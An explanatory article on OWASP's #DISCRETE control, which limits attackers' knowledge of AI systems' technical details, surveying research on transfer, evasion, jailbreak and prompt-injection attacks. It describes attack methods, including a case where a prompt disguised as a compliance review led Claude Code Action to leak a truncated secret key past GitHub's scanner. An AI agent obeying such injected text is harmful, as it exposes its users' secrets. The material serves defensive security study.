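# Protecting the technical details of AI systems as information assets

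## What the control is and what it is meant to prevent

Protecting the technical details of an AI system is a security measure: an organisation limits who can find out how it built, trained, configured, tested and defended the system. The aim is to make attacks harder to prepare. Most attacks on AI systems have to fit their target, and an attacker who already knows the target can pick a method that suits it and adjust that method before the first attempt. The measure goes by the name #DISCRETE in OWASP's *General controls*, a chapter of the AI Exchange, which is a free online guide to AI security from a non-profit foundation for software security. (The spelling is the guide's own; the sense is "discreet".)

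### The parts of an AI system

Most AI systems are built around a model, a program whose behaviour comes mainly from numbers that a computer adjusted while working through examples, called training data. These numbers are the model's parameters, or weights, and a large language model has billions of them. The architecture is the plan of the calculation that uses them, which sets out how many layers of arithmetic there are, what kind they are, and how they connect. Hyperparameters are settings that engineers choose before training begins, such as how big a correction the computer makes after each error.

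The ordinary software around the model has its own technical details. A chatbot's operator writes a system prompt, a set of instructions that the model receives before the user's input. Filters inspect what users send and what the model returns, and block anything that scores above a chosen threshold. Some systems look up documents and add them to the user's question, which is called retrieval-augmented generation. Others are agents, in which the model can call tools, for example to send an email or run code. Every project also produces design notes, experiment logs and test reports. Test reports may be the most useful of these to an attacker because they can list the attacks that worked.

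A technical detail is any fact about how an AI system works, or how its makers built, tested or defended it, that could help someone attack it. OWASP's list of AI assets for organisations to protect includes training and test data, parameters, hyperparameters, system prompts, the model's intended behaviour, and documentation of its development, including experiments. The list does not name filter thresholds, though an attacker would want them as much as most of the assets it does name.

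### Assets, controls and the management system

An information asset is information that an organisation has recorded as worth protecting, with a named owner. If a threshold appears in an engineer's slides but not in the organisation's register, no one is responsible for deciding who may see it, even though it is just as useful to an attacker.

A control is a measure that reduces a security risk, such as a locked door, a password rule or a training course. An organisation's information security management system (ISMS) is the set of policies, roles and procedures it uses to choose its controls and keep them working. The international standard ISO/IEC 27001 specifies what an ISMS must contain. Many companies already have one for their customer data and networks. OWASP also calls the ISMS a "security program", and wants it to cover the whole life of an AI system, from data collection onwards.

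### How much an attacker knows

Security researchers sort attackers by their knowledge of the target. In March 2025, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a standard set of terms for this in *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025).

A white-box attacker has full knowledge of the system, including its architecture, hyperparameters and training data. The definition also includes attackers who know which defences are in place and design around them. Few real attackers know this much, and researchers assume it mainly to test a system against the worst case. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about the system beyond its inputs and outputs. Vassilev and colleagues call black-box attacks the most practical, since they need only the interface that every user has.

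Everything between the two is grey-box. One attacker might know the architecture but not the parameters. Another might have the parameters but know nothing about the training data, or might hold similar data and know which features the system extracts from it. #DISCRETE is meant to keep people near the black-box end of this range. This matters even when an attacker can read the training data or source code but cannot change either, because, as Vassilev and colleagues point out, such an attacker may still be able to mount a stronger attack.

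### The text of #DISCRETE

Under this control, organisations minimise access to technical details that could help attackers. OWASP gives the objective as reducing the information that attackers can use to select and tailor their attacks, which lowers the probability that an attack succeeds. Attackers select a method by working out what sort of model the target is and looking up what works on that sort. They then tailor the method to the particular model's input format and filters. The control does not reduce the damage done by an attack that succeeds, so other controls have to deal with that.

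The advice on implementation is to make technical details an asset in the ISMS. OWASP expects five things to follow:

- asset management, so that somebody lists the details and owns them;
- classification, which gives each one a label for how sensitive it is and therefore how staff must handle it;
- awareness education, in which people learn that a table of hyperparameters can be sensitive;
- policy, meaning written rules on who may see or release what;
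- risk analysis, where the organisation asks what an attacker could do with each detail.

For most organisations, this control extends the existing ISMS. The people who run the ISMS know how to classify documents, but they may not know that a data scientist's experiment log should be classified too. OWASP notes that the control's one peculiarity is that technical data science details can be sensitive. Elsewhere in the same chapter, its example of awareness training is telling engineers not to leave their documentation lying around.

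Three examples accompany the control, and they are more varied than its five parts. The first is to consider the risk when publishing technical articles about the system. The second is to consider, when choosing a type of model, that technology less familiar to attackers has an advantage. This is a design decision rather than a way of handling documents. The third is to minimise technical details in the model's output. A classifier that returns a score to six decimal places when the user needs only a yes or no reveals more than necessary, as does an error message that includes a version number. OWASP adds that organisations must weigh these measures against their transparency duties, which may require them to be more open about the model.

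### The MITRE version

MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026) includes a mitigation that closely resembles #DISCRETE, numbered AML.M0000 and titled "Limit Public Release of Information". MITRE is an American non-profit that does research for the US government. ATLAS is its catalogue of the techniques that attackers use against AI systems, along with mitigations, which MITRE describes as security concepts and classes of technology that can prevent an attack from succeeding. AML.M0000 covers technical information about the "AI stack", roughly the model together with the software and services that a product runs on. Both controls limit what is made public because attackers use such information to choose targets and tailor attacks.

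MITRE also suggests limiting the release of organisational facts, such as physical locations, researchers' names and the structure of departments, because outsiders may infer the techniques, architectures or datasets from them. For example, an attacker could find out who works on the product, then read that person's papers to learn which methods the team favours. An organisation that lists only engineering documents as sensitive would overlook this risk. However, few employers could hide their researchers' names for long, and many would not want to.

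AML.M0000 is narrower in other respects. It covers only public release, whereas #DISCRETE also covers access inside the organisation and the model's output. MITRE splits those matters among other mitigations: AML.M0001 covers published models and datasets, AML.M0002 covers the precision of a predictive model's output, and AML.M0005 covers internal access to models and data. One OWASP control can therefore correspond to several ATLAS entries.

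The catalogue is more helpful than #DISCRETE on how attackers use public information. One of its main headings is reconnaissance, which means gathering information about a target before attacking it. MITRE describes attackers who search conference papers and preprints, company websites, app stores and public code repositories. It lists technical blogs separately because they often contain more practical detail than papers, such as the frameworks in use and something about how the product calls the model. Attackers also look up published research on the weaknesses of the kind of model they have identified. Some reconnaissance involves contacting the target, for example by emailing a service address and studying the reply for signs that an AI agent manages the inbox.

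MITRE links AML.M0000 to fifteen techniques and gives a reason for each link. Four concern the configuration of agents: what tools an agent has, which events trigger it, and how its output reaches code that the computer will execute. MITRE does not link the control to active scanning or to copying a model by querying it. That makes sense because both work on the running product, so withholding a document would not prevent either.

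### An invented attack

An online marketplace might use an image model to catch counterfeit handbags. Sellers upload photographs, the model gives each one a score between 0 and 1 for how likely the bag is to be fake, and the marketplace blocks the listing if the score is above 0.7. A counterfeiter wants photographs of fake bags to pass.

The counterfeiter begins by gathering public information, without breaking into anything. In a post on the marketplace's engineering blog, the team named the public image model it started from and mentioned that the system shrinks every photograph to 224 pixels square. Slides from one engineer's conference talk are still online and show the 0.7 threshold.

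The counterfeiter next builds a surrogate model, which stands in for the target while the attacker prepares. (MITRE calls it a proxy model.) To build it, the counterfeiter downloads the same public model and trains it further on a few hundred photographs of real and fake bags. The surrogate differs from the marketplace's model, but the counterfeiter has all of the surrogate's parameters and can therefore treat it as a white box. For each pixel in a photograph, a computer can calculate whether brightening or darkening it would lower the "fake" score. The counterfeiter shifts every pixel very slightly in the direction that lowers the score, then repeats the calculation. After enough rounds, the surrogate's score for a fake bag has dropped from 0.95 to 0.2, and a person sees no difference in the picture. Such an input is an adversarial example, and using it to change the model's prediction is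 an evasion attack.

The counterfeiter then tests the attack on the real system by uploading one altered photograph from a throwaway account. If it passes, the counterfeiter uploads altered photographs of the rest of the stock. Success depends on transfer, the tendency of an attack prepared on one model to work on another. According to MITRE, an attack transfers only if the surrogate is close enough to the target.

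Suppose the marketplace had kept some of these details secret. Without the name of the public model, the counterfeiter would have to guess, perhaps by training several surrogates and looking for a picture that fools them all. If the counterfeiter didn't know the image size, the shrinking step might average away the tiny changes to the pixels. And without the threshold, the counterfeiter couldn't tell how much to alter the image to get the listing past the marketplace without making the picture look odd to buyers.

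The counterfeiter can fill each of these gaps by uploading test pictures and watching what happens. But those uploads appear in the marketplace's logs, whereas nobody can observe tests run on a private computer. MITRE describes such black-box attacks as generally less effective than white-box ones, because they need more queries and go through an interface that the victim may be monitoring. Much of the value of withholding a detail probably comes from the extra attempts an attacker has to make and the chance that somebody notices them. Experiments are needed to measure how large this effect is in practice.

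Nothing in the example stops the attack outright. A patient counterfeiter could ignore the blog, upload thousands of photographs, record which ones the marketplace blocks, and train a surrogate model on those results. MITRE recommends countering this by limiting the number of queries and making the output less precise.

### Why this is different from guarding the weights

Preventing the theft of a model's weights is a separate job that overlaps with this control. Someone who steals the weights has the working model and can run it, sell it or prepare white-box attacks on it offline. OWASP mentions the parameters both as intellectual property and as material for preparing attacks. Organisations protect the weights mainly by restricting access to model storage and by encryption. The weights belong in the same register as the other technical details, as one entry among many.

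Documentation is harder to keep track of than model weights. The weights of a large model are an enormous file stored in a few known places, and they usually get out because someone took them. A description of the filters may be two pages long, exist in a dozen copies and be shared outside the organisation in an approved slide deck. MITRE also names SharePoint and Confluence, two common systems for sharing documents at work, among the places that attackers search. Many organisations have no secret weights to steal, because they build on a model that anyone can download or rent. The parts specific to their product are the system prompt, the tools, the filters and the test results, nearly all of which are text.

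One of the case studies collected by MITRE shows how an attacker can use such details. In a laboratory test, researchers examined Claude Code Action, which lets Anthropic's Claude model work on software projects hosted on GitHub. They read the tool's code and found that shell commands could run in a sealed-off environment stripped of passwords and keys, while the built-in tool for reading files ran outside it. They then wrote a prompt, disguised as a compliance review, that led Claude to use the file reader and reveal a secret access key without its first few characters, which kept GitHub's scanner for leaked keys from recognising it. The researchers needed to know which tool ran where, but they did not need Claude's weights.

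## How much attackers gain from knowing technical details

Researchers can measure how much a secret detail helps attackers by running the same attack with and without it and comparing the success rates. If an attack gets past a filter 60 times in 100 when the attacker has read the filter's manual, and 40 times in 100 otherwise, reading the manual raises the success rate by 20 percentage points. Published experiments rarely isolate one detail this cleanly. Many change several details at once, and some give the informed attacker a complete copy of the model, which is much more than a leaked document would normally provide.

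### Attackers without the right data

*Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models* (Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua, 2025) compared an attacker who knew everything about a Bayesian model with one who did not know its prior or its training data. A Bayesian model starts from a prior, which is a set of assumptions about its parameters, revises those assumptions using the training data, and gives an uncertainty with each prediction. The model tested was very simple, predicting one number from two others, and all the data were synthetic. The less informed attacker used a different dataset from the same source and assumed a narrower prior than the real one.

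Both attackers could alter the inputs slightly and tried to push the forecast from −0.5 to 3. They did about equally well with small alterations, but the attacker with the wrong data and prior fell well behind once the permitted change exceeded 0.3. The informed attacker reached the target at roughly that point, so the less informed attacker probably had more trouble judging how far to push than in which direction.

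In another attack, the attacker tried to quadruple the variance of the forecast without moving its average. The less informed attacker never succeeded, however large the permitted change. Arce and colleagues take this as a sign that obscurity can help. But the goal was hard, and in a related test in the same paper, even an attacker with full knowledge could not fully reach it. And because the prior and the data changed together, the result does not show which of them mattered more to the attacker.

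The same paper also hides one detail at a time, with results that are less encouraging for defenders. The data describe 4,898 white wines by 11 laboratory measurements. A small neural network predicts each wine's quality, and a formula turns the quality into a market value. A dishonest winery wants to misreport its measurements slightly, so that a bottle worth about 1.4 looks as if it were worth 3. It therefore starts about 1.6 short of its target. With changes of size 0.5 and full knowledge of the network, the winery hits the target. With less knowledge, it misses by these amounts:

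- almost nothing, if it has the right data but the wrong architecture;
- 0.43, if it knows only the seven most predictive measurements;
- 0.73, if it has only a third of the training data;
- 1.36, if it knows only the seven least predictive measurements.

Arce and colleagues call the losses modest and describe even the attack with the seven weakest measurements as reasonably effective. That seems generous, since this attack leaves most of the original gap open. When the winery tried to reshape the whole forecast, including its uncertainty, only being limited to the weak measurements made it much less effective. With the seven best measurements, it did better at small changes than with full knowledge.

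The researchers ran each attack only four times, against a single network with three hidden neurons, so the exact figures matter less than the order of the results. Hiding the architecture gave almost no protection against an attacker who had the data.

### Why an attack on one model works on another

It may seem odd that an attacker can prepare against the wrong architecture and lose nothing. The explanation lies in gradients. When a model classifies an input, its loss is a number that measures how wrong the answer is. The gradient of the loss is a list with one entry for each input feature (for an image, each pixel), and each entry gives how fast the loss rises as that feature increases. An attacker wants to raise the loss as much as possible while keeping the total change small. For very small changes, the best move is a step straight along the gradient:

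δ = ε × g / ‖g‖

Here g is the gradient, ‖g‖ is its length, δ is the perturbation added to the input, and ε is the size of the perturbation that the attacker allows.

An attacker who cannot see the target has to use the gradient of a surrogate model, s, in place of the target's gradient, t. The target's loss then rises by about

δ · t = ε × ‖t‖ × cos θ

where θ is the angle between the two gradients. (The dot between δ and t means that one multiplies the entries pair by pair and adds up the results.) If the gradients point the same way, cos θ is 1 and the surrogate is as good as the real thing. If they are at right angles, cos θ is 0 and the attack does nothing.

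Suppose a target model has only two input features, its gradient is (3, 4), and the attacker allows a change of size 0.1. The gradient has length 5, so an attacker who knows it uses the perturbation 0.1 × (3, 4) / 5 = (0.06, 0.08), which raises the loss by 0.06 × 3 + 0.08 × 4 = 0.50. A fairly similar surrogate might have the gradient (4, 3). Its perturbation is (0.08, 0.06), which raises the target's loss by 0.08 × 3 + 0.06 × 4 = 0.48. This is 96% of the full effect, even though both entries of the surrogate's gradient are wrong by a quarter or more. A surrogate with the gradient (4, −3) would not help the attacker, because the target's loss would rise by 0.08 × 3 − 0.06 × 4 = 0.

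Many attacks on images limit the change to each pixel instead of the total change. The best perturbation is then δ = ε × sign(g), which moves every pixel up or down by the full ε. The gradients (3, 4) and (4, 3) have the same signs, so both give the perturbation (0.1, 0.1), and an attacker who cannot see the target does as well here as one who can.

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018) gave this explanation in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* and presented it at a security conference in 2019. Earlier researchers had seen attacks transfer but could not say when they would. In one test on handwritten eights and nines, Demontis and colleagues trained the target on 5,900 images and the surrogates on 5,900 different ones, and never queried the target.

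They identified two factors besides the angle. A target whose own gradients are large is easier to harm, whichever surrogate the attacker uses. Simple surrogates also tend to work better than complicated ones, because the loss of a complicated model depends heavily on which examples were in its training set. An attack built on a complicated model may therefore exploit a quirk that the target does not share.

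Hiding a detail helps only if it leaves the attacker with a surrogate model whose gradient points in a different direction from the target's. When developers train on similar data for the same task, an ordinary guess is often good enough. Attackers can also average an attack over several candidate models, weighting each by how likely they think it is to match the target, as Arce and colleagues describe.

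### Architecture

Serrano, Umlil and Thomas (2026), in *Deepfake detectors are DUMB*, tested five programs that detect faked images of faces. They attacked each detector with images prepared on that detector and with images prepared on the other four. They used three attacks: FGSM, which takes one step along the signs of the gradient; PGD, which takes several smaller steps; and FPBA, which specifically targets deepfake detectors by disturbing frequency patterns as well as pixels. The table gives the percentage of attacked images that the detectors got wrong.

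| Test images and attack | Prepared on the same detector | Prepared on another architecture | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| FaceForensics++, PGD | 99.6 | 89.8 | 9.8 |
| FaceForensics++, FGSM | 71.7 | 56.5 | 15.2 |
| FaceForensics++, FPBA | 85.8 | 59.9 | 25.9 |
| Celeb-DF-V2, PGD | 65.1 | 66.7 | −1.6 |
| Celeb-DF-V2, FGSM | 48.4 | 49.2 | −0.8 |
| Celeb-DF-V2, FPBA | 45.5 | 51.5 | −6.0 |

All the detectors were trained on FaceForensics++. On test images from that collection, having the right detector gave attackers an advantage of 10 to 26 points. The advantage disappeared on Celeb-DF-V2, which none of the detectors had trained on. Serrano and colleagues treat this as the case of an attacker who lacks the defender's data. However, the surrogates and the targets had the same training data throughout, and only the test images changed, so these figures do not measure how much keeping training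 data secret would help.

Even the figures for FaceForensics++ probably overstate the value of knowing the architecture alone, because the informed attacker had the trained detector, including its parameters. Someone who knew only that a company uses Xception, one of the five architectures, would have to train a copy, and the copy would differ from the original.

Serrano and colleagues then used adversarial training, retraining the detectors on a mixture of ordinary and attacked images. Once the detectors had been retrained on all three attacks, images prepared on the original version of the same detector succeeded 1.1% of the time, compared with 20.1% for images prepared on other architectures. Knowing the architecture now lowered an attacker's success rate by 19 percentage points, because the retraining covered exactly the attacks that someone with old information would make. An attacker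 relying on a two-year-old conference talk might therefore do worse than one who had never seen it.

The results on FaceForensics++ are consistent with those of an earlier, broader experiment. *Your Attack Is Too DUMB* (2023) reports about 13,000 tests of 14 attacks on three image tasks. Attacks were noticeably less effective when the surrogate differed from the target in architecture, data source, or class balance (the share of training examples in each class), which few organisations would think to protect.

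### The base model and its name

A company can build a product by further training (fine-tuning) a public model, called the base model. *One Leak Away* (Tan, Wen and colleagues, 2025) tested such products against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to do what its makers trained it to refuse. The jailbreaks worked 49.8% of the time on average when attackers had full access to the product's model, 21.9% when they knew only its base model, and 13.1% when they did not know even that. Knowing the base model therefore raised the average success rate by about 9 percentage points, though for two of the eight base models, attackers who did not know it did better. All eight were small models from 2023 and 2024.

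Fine-tuning leaves much of a model's internal processing unchanged, which may be why weaknesses survive it. Knowing the base model can also let an attacker avoid querying the product. According to *Reasoning Inconsistencies and How to Mitigate Them in Deep Learning* (2025), black-box attacks on image models can need between 1,000 and 100,000 queries for each altered image. Simple attacks that used the public base model and some knowledge of how the target's makers had tuned it outperformed black-box attacks and needed few queries. An attacker who makes fewer queries leaves fewer traces in the target's logs.

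Knowing only a model's name seems to help attackers much less. Alizadeh, Samei and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Prompt Injection Attacks Can Leak Personal Data Observed by LLM Agents*, tested an imaginary banking assistant that ran on GPT-4o, a 2024 model from OpenAI. They used prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent will read. The attack succeeded 12.69% of the time when the hidden text addressed "the model", 14.25% when it used the correct model name, and 11.1% when it used a wrong one. Adding the customer's real first name, which is not a technical detail, raised the rate to 15.8%. The banking test contained only 16 user tasks, so a difference of a point or two may be due to chance.

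### The defence in use

Organisations sometimes announce that they have hardened a model against attack. Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2025), in *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, studied how much such an announcement helps attackers. They ran nine transfer attacks on image classifiers, using 181 models, some of which had a defence against adversarial examples. The models classified images from either CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten classes, or ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes.

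Attacks were most effective when the surrogate and the target were either both defended or both undefended. Attacks prepared on undefended surrogates lowered the accuracy of defended CIFAR-10 models by 2.54 points on average, compared with 9.00 points for attacks prepared on a defended surrogate of medium strength. On ImageNet, the drops were 1.70 and 4.22 points. A mismatch weakened attacks much more when the target was undefended. Undefended CIFAR-10 models lost 71.43 points to attacks from undefended surrogates but only 20.85 to attacks from the defended one.

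In tests by Fenaux and colleagues, knowing whether the target had a defence was enough for the attacker. They prepared attacks on ten defended surrogates, from the weakest to the strongest, and found no consistent link between how strong a surrogate's defence was and how well the attacks worked. They did not test what an attacker would gain by knowing exactly which defence the target used.

These figures all compare a right guess with a wrong one, and a competent attacker would not guess at random. Fenaux and colleagues therefore used game theory to work out what happens when attacker and defender both choose well. In the VNI-FGSM attack on CIFAR-10, for example, an attacker with a defended surrogate can make the target misclassify 29% to 30% of the images, whether or not the target has a defence. With an undefended surrogate, the figure is 86% against an undefended target and 16% against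 a defended one. A sensible defender therefore uses a defence, and a sensible attacker expects this and uses a defended surrogate, so announcing the defence changes nothing. Across all nine attacks and both sets of images, the announcement raised the share of misclassified images by at most 1.04 percentage points, and in 7 of the 18 combinations it made no difference.

A defended CIFAR-10 model loses 6.46 points more to an attacker who guesses a hidden detail correctly than to one who guesses wrong. But keeping that detail secret reduces the loss by about a point at most, because secrecy helps little when the attacker can work out the likely answer.

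Other work since Demontis and colleagues complicates the advice on choosing a surrogate. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) reports that surrogates with adversarial training produced stronger attacks on every kind of target, whereas Fenaux and colleagues found that attacks made with defended surrogates were much weaker against undefended targets. One possible reason is that *Defense That Attacks* allowed larger changes to the images, up to 16 (presumably on the usual scale of 0 to 255), compared with 4 in the ImageNet tests by Fenaux and colleagues. If the result in *Defense That Attacks* holds, an attacker has even less need to know whether the target has a defence.

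*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) warns that tests can make attacks look more transferable than they are. Systems with similar defences tend to remain sensitive at the same pixels, so a well-chosen surrogate can produce a high success rate under a lenient test. Some published success rates may therefore reflect the researchers' skill in picking a surrogate.

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) found that attackers who knew how a defence worked and adapted to it got past 12 recent language model defences, most of them more than 90% of the time. In the original tests of most of these defences, attackers had success rates near zero. The attackers in the study also put in far more effort than the original testers had, so it does not show how much of the difference came from knowledge. It was designed to test defences on the assumption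 that the attacker knows the design, which is Kerckhoffs's principle in cryptography.

### The Cylance case

Researchers control how attackers differ in laboratory studies, but real attackers use whatever they can find. Documented cases from the field are fairly scarce. *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI–Based Systems* (Foundjem, Tidjon and colleagues, 2025) collects 93 threats to machine learning, of which 55 came from academic papers, 26 from MITRE's ATLAS and 12 from the AI Incident Database, a public record of harm involving AI.

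In July 2019, Adi Ashkenazy and Shahar Zini of the security company Skylight Cyber published a way to evade Cylance's malware detector, which scored files with a machine-learning model instead of relying on a list of known viruses. They had no access to Cylance's internal documents. According to MITRE's account, they began with public talks and Cylance's patent filings.

They also had the product, as any customer would. They switched on its detailed logging, which revealed how it scored files and how it combined its models. From this they learned that a second model could overrule the main one if a file looked trustworthy enough. They also noticed that the product had a strong bias towards one video game. They added text from the game to malicious files, and the detector accepted them. The method worked on all ten of the most common malicious programs of May 2019, and on close to 90% of a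 larger sample of 384.

The case shows that partial knowledge can be enough for a very effective attack. It doesn't show how much that knowledge helped, because nobody ran the same attack without the talks, the patents or the logs. The researchers learned where to look from the talks and patents, but the decisive facts seem to have come from the product. If so, a stricter policy on conference talks might have delayed them without stopping them. Less informative logs, which also fall under #DISCRETE, would probably have hindered them more.

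### The gain for each type of detail

The general claim that knowledge helps attackers is common. Guo, Qian and colleagues (2025) write in *Beyond Vulnerabilities*, a survey of attacks on image systems, that partial knowledge can significantly improve an attacker's success rate, but they give no figure. Most existing figures come from image classifiers and provide little evidence about the written details that many companies have to protect, such as system prompts and filter settings. The table also includes the tokenizer, which splits text into the pieces a language model reads. "Not measured" means that none of the experiments described above isolated the detail.

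| Detail | Gain from knowledge | Quality of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Almost none for the wine model. 10 to 26 points for deepfake detectors on familiar images, and none on unfamiliar ones | Moderate. In the tests by Serrano and colleagues, the informed attacker also had the parameters |
| Training data | With a third of the data, the winery closed a little over half of the gap that full knowledge closed | Weak. One very small network, tested by Arce and colleagues |
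| Prior and training data together | Without them, an attack on the model's uncertainty always failed | Weak. Two input features and invented data |
| Input features | The winery missed its target by 0.43 with the best seven features and by 1.36 with the worst seven | Weak. The same small network |
| Class balance | Noticeable | Moderate. Many tests in *Your Attack Is Too DUMB*, all on images |
| Base model | About 9 points on average | Moderate. Tan and colleagues used eight small base models, and the gain was negative for two |
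| Model name | About 1.6 points | Weak. Alizadeh and colleagues used one model and 16 tasks |
| Whether the model has a defence | For defended models, 6.5 points on CIFAR-10 and 2.5 on ImageNet, compared with a wrong guess. At most about 1 point if the attacker chooses well | Good for image classifiers. Fenaux and colleagues used nine attacks and 181 models |
| How the defence works | Unknown, although informed attackers beat most of 12 defences more than 90% of the time | Weak as a measure of the gain. Nasr and colleagues combined knowledge with greater effort |
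| Training settings | Not measured separately from the base model | None |
| Tokenizer | Not measured | None |
| System prompt | Not measured | None |
| Filter thresholds | Not measured | None |
| Internal test results | Not measured | None |

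## How far to rely on secrecy

Many security engineers would object to #DISCRETE on principle, whatever the success rates. Their slogan is "no security through obscurity", meaning that a system is not secure if its safety depends on attackers not knowing how it works. The idea comes from nineteenth-century military ciphers, and the original argument was narrower than the slogan.

### Kerckhoffs, Shannon and open design

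In *La cryptographie militaire* (January 1883), the Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs set out six requirements for a cipher that an army could use for years. The second was that the system must not need secrecy ("qu'il n'exige pas le secret") and must cause no trouble if it falls into enemy hands. The third concerned the key, the short word or number that sets up the cipher for particular messages. Correspondents had to be able to remember the key without notes and change it whenever they liked.

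Kerckhoffs used "secrecy" to mean hiding the material parts of the system, such as tables, code dictionaries and machines. He argued that even if every clerk is loyal, the enemy may capture a copy of a dictionary in any skirmish when many officers carry it, so an army can safely give a secret system only to its top commanders. A company whose chatbot is safe only while a design document stays private has a similar problem, because engineers, contractors and suppliers all need the document.

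Some officers argued that a cipher only had to hold for three or four hours, because orders in battle don't matter for longer than that. Kerckhoffs replied that some messages stay sensitive for much longer, such as those from a besieged town to the army coming to relieve it. Also, once the enemy has broken one message, it can immediately read every later message in the same key. Many attacks on AI systems are just as quick to reuse. Anyone can paste a jailbreak in seconds, even if it took weeks to find.

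The American mathematician Claude Shannon also assumed, in *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949), that "the enemy knows the system being used". He called this assumption pessimistic and therefore safe, but realistic in the long run, because a designer must expect the enemy to find out eventually.

Shannon also pointed out that an unknown type of cipher can be treated as one more part of the key. It is a small part. A cipher that swaps the letters of the alphabet for one another has 26 × 25 × 24 × … × 1 possible keys, or about 4 × 10²⁶. If an eavesdropper does not know which of three types of cipher the sender used, and each has about that many keys, the number of possibilities triples, whereas adding a single letter to the alphabet would multiply it by 27. Likewise, if a product might be built on any of eight public models, an attacker who prepares for all eight does about eight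 times the work. By comparison, a modern key of 128 random binary digits has about 3 × 10³⁸ possible values.

Saltzer and Schroeder extended the idea from ciphers to computers in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) and called it "open design". They wrote, in a passage quoted in Shostack's *Friday Star Wars*, that the design should not be secret and that protection should depend on keys or passwords, which are easier to guard. Reviewers can then examine the mechanism without weakening it, and sceptical users can check it for themselves.

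### Why a key makes a better secret than a design

*Security by Obscurity*, a blog post from Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy, gives two reasons for preferring secret keys to secret designs. People can easily use different keys at different times and places, so losing one does limited harm. And if a computer picks the key at random, anyone can calculate how much work it would take to guess it, whereas nobody can do that for a design. In *(Re)-introducing La Cryptographie Militaire*, Gantmann and Akhawe think that people who cite Kerckhoffs often forget his requirement that the key be replaceable.

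Some details of an AI system are much easier to replace than others. An operator can rewrite a system prompt or move a filter threshold in minutes. Changing the architecture or training set requires retraining the model, which may take weeks and a lot of money, so a leaked description of either can stay accurate for years.

Prompts and thresholds therefore resemble keys, but they are much easier to guess. A threshold between 0 and 1 with two decimal places has about a hundred possible values. An attacker who can prepare inputs with known scores and see which ones the filter blocks can halve the range with each try and find the threshold in about seven tries. If the operator moves it, the attacker needs about seven more. A rewritten system prompt still has to describe the same product and forbid much the same things, so the old version remains a good guide to the new one. In most AI systems,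 only ordinary passwords and access keys fully meet the test.

### Why researchers assume an informed attacker

Suppose a company hires attackers to test a filter, tells them nothing about it, and they fail. The company cannot tell whether the filter is strong or the attackers lacked one fact that may soon become public. If the attackers fail despite having all the documents, their failure is evidence that the filter itself is strong. The result also covers less informed attackers of similar skill and effort, since the informed attackers could have ignored the documents.

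This is why researchers who study robustness, a model's ability to keep working properly under attack, generally assume that the attacker knows the defence. Work by Nasr and colleagues on language model defences shows how misleading an easier test can be. Researchers also have a practical reason for the assumption, because they publish their defences, whereas a company can keep its defences secret.

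### The case for secrecy

Kerckhoffs could tell the army to give up secret systems because he believed it could have a cipher strong enough to be secure without them. Shannon later proved that perfect secrecy is possible, provided there are at least as many keys as possible messages. The ciphers in everyday use lack that guarantee but are more convenient, and they have withstood decades of public attack.

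AI developers have no equivalent of encryption to rely on. Mathematical guarantees exist for some image classifiers, but they cover only small changes of a specified kind, and there is no general guarantee that a language model will resist every jailbreak. Publishing the details of a weak filter does not make it stronger. CITP makes a similar point about the military, which has to hide a troopship's route because it cannot encrypt the ship.

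Secrecy can also delay attacks. *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* compared attacks on publicly disclosed software flaws with attacks on flaws disclosed only to a limited group. Public disclosure made attacks spread faster, increased the share of the target population they reached, and raised the risk of a first attack after the report. The effect is probably smaller for most technical details of AI systems, because a specific flaw in ordinary software is more immediately useful to an attacker than, say, the number of layers in a model.

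*Gaming Security by Obscurity* defends secrecy on theoretical grounds. Modern cryptography assumes that attackers have limited computing power but will eventually discover every practical method of attack. Real attackers also have limited skill in reasoning and programming, and they must use some of it to work out a hidden design.

AI is making that skill easier to obtain. The security writer Bruce Schneier says that current models, including open-source ones, are getting very good at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. In *Core Collapse*, the Cloud Security Alliance argues that AI makes attackers more efficient, and that defenders should respond mainly with stronger security boundaries that make attacks more complicated. The paper's model is conceptual and has no measured quantities. But if an AI agent can work out a hidden design in an afternoon, secrecy hinders attackers less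 than it did when the job took an expert a month.

### Swire's model

Peter Swire, a law professor who had been the Clinton administration's chief counsellor for privacy, tried to work out when secrecy helps. His example in *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security* (2001) was a pit covered with leaves, which works very well against the first trespasser but badly against the second if the first survived or a friend saw the fall. Swire therefore considered whether attackers can try repeatedly, how much they learn from each attempt, and whether they can pass on what they learn.

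Swire's finished article appeared in 2004, and Harvard's Cybersecurity Wiki summarises it in *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*. Swire weighs how much disclosure helps attackers against how much it helps defenders, which gives four cases. The AI examples in this table are not Swire's.

| | Helps defenders little | Helps defenders a lot |
|---|---|---|
| **Helps attackers little** | Public domain: a chatbot's maker says that it runs on a large language model | Open source: a team publishes the design of a widely used filter that attackers already understand |
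| **Helps attackers a lot** | Military: a company reveals its own filter thresholds | Information sharing: a researcher reveals a new jailbreak that works on many companies' products |

In *New paper on Security and Obscurity* (2004), which announced the article, Swire concluded that "no security through obscurity" and the wartime slogan "loose lips sink ships" are both often wrong.

### The model applied to a hosted AI system

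A hosted model runs on the operator's computers, and users reach it over the internet. Attacks take very little effort to try, which weakens the case for relying on secrecy. Swire mentioned in 2001 that US military computers were attacked more than 10,000 times a month, and that a trap that works ten times will probably fail at some point over that many attempts. One person with a script could send a chatbot that many prompts in a day.

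Aitel (2004) told Swire on the Full Disclosure mailing list that an attacker can run any program as many times as necessary. Swire replied that this isn't true when the program is on somebody else's system and the attacker lacks continuous access. A hosted model is on somebody else's system, but its customers can usually reach it at any hour. The operator can limit queries and close accounts, which makes repeated attempts harder but rarely prevents them.

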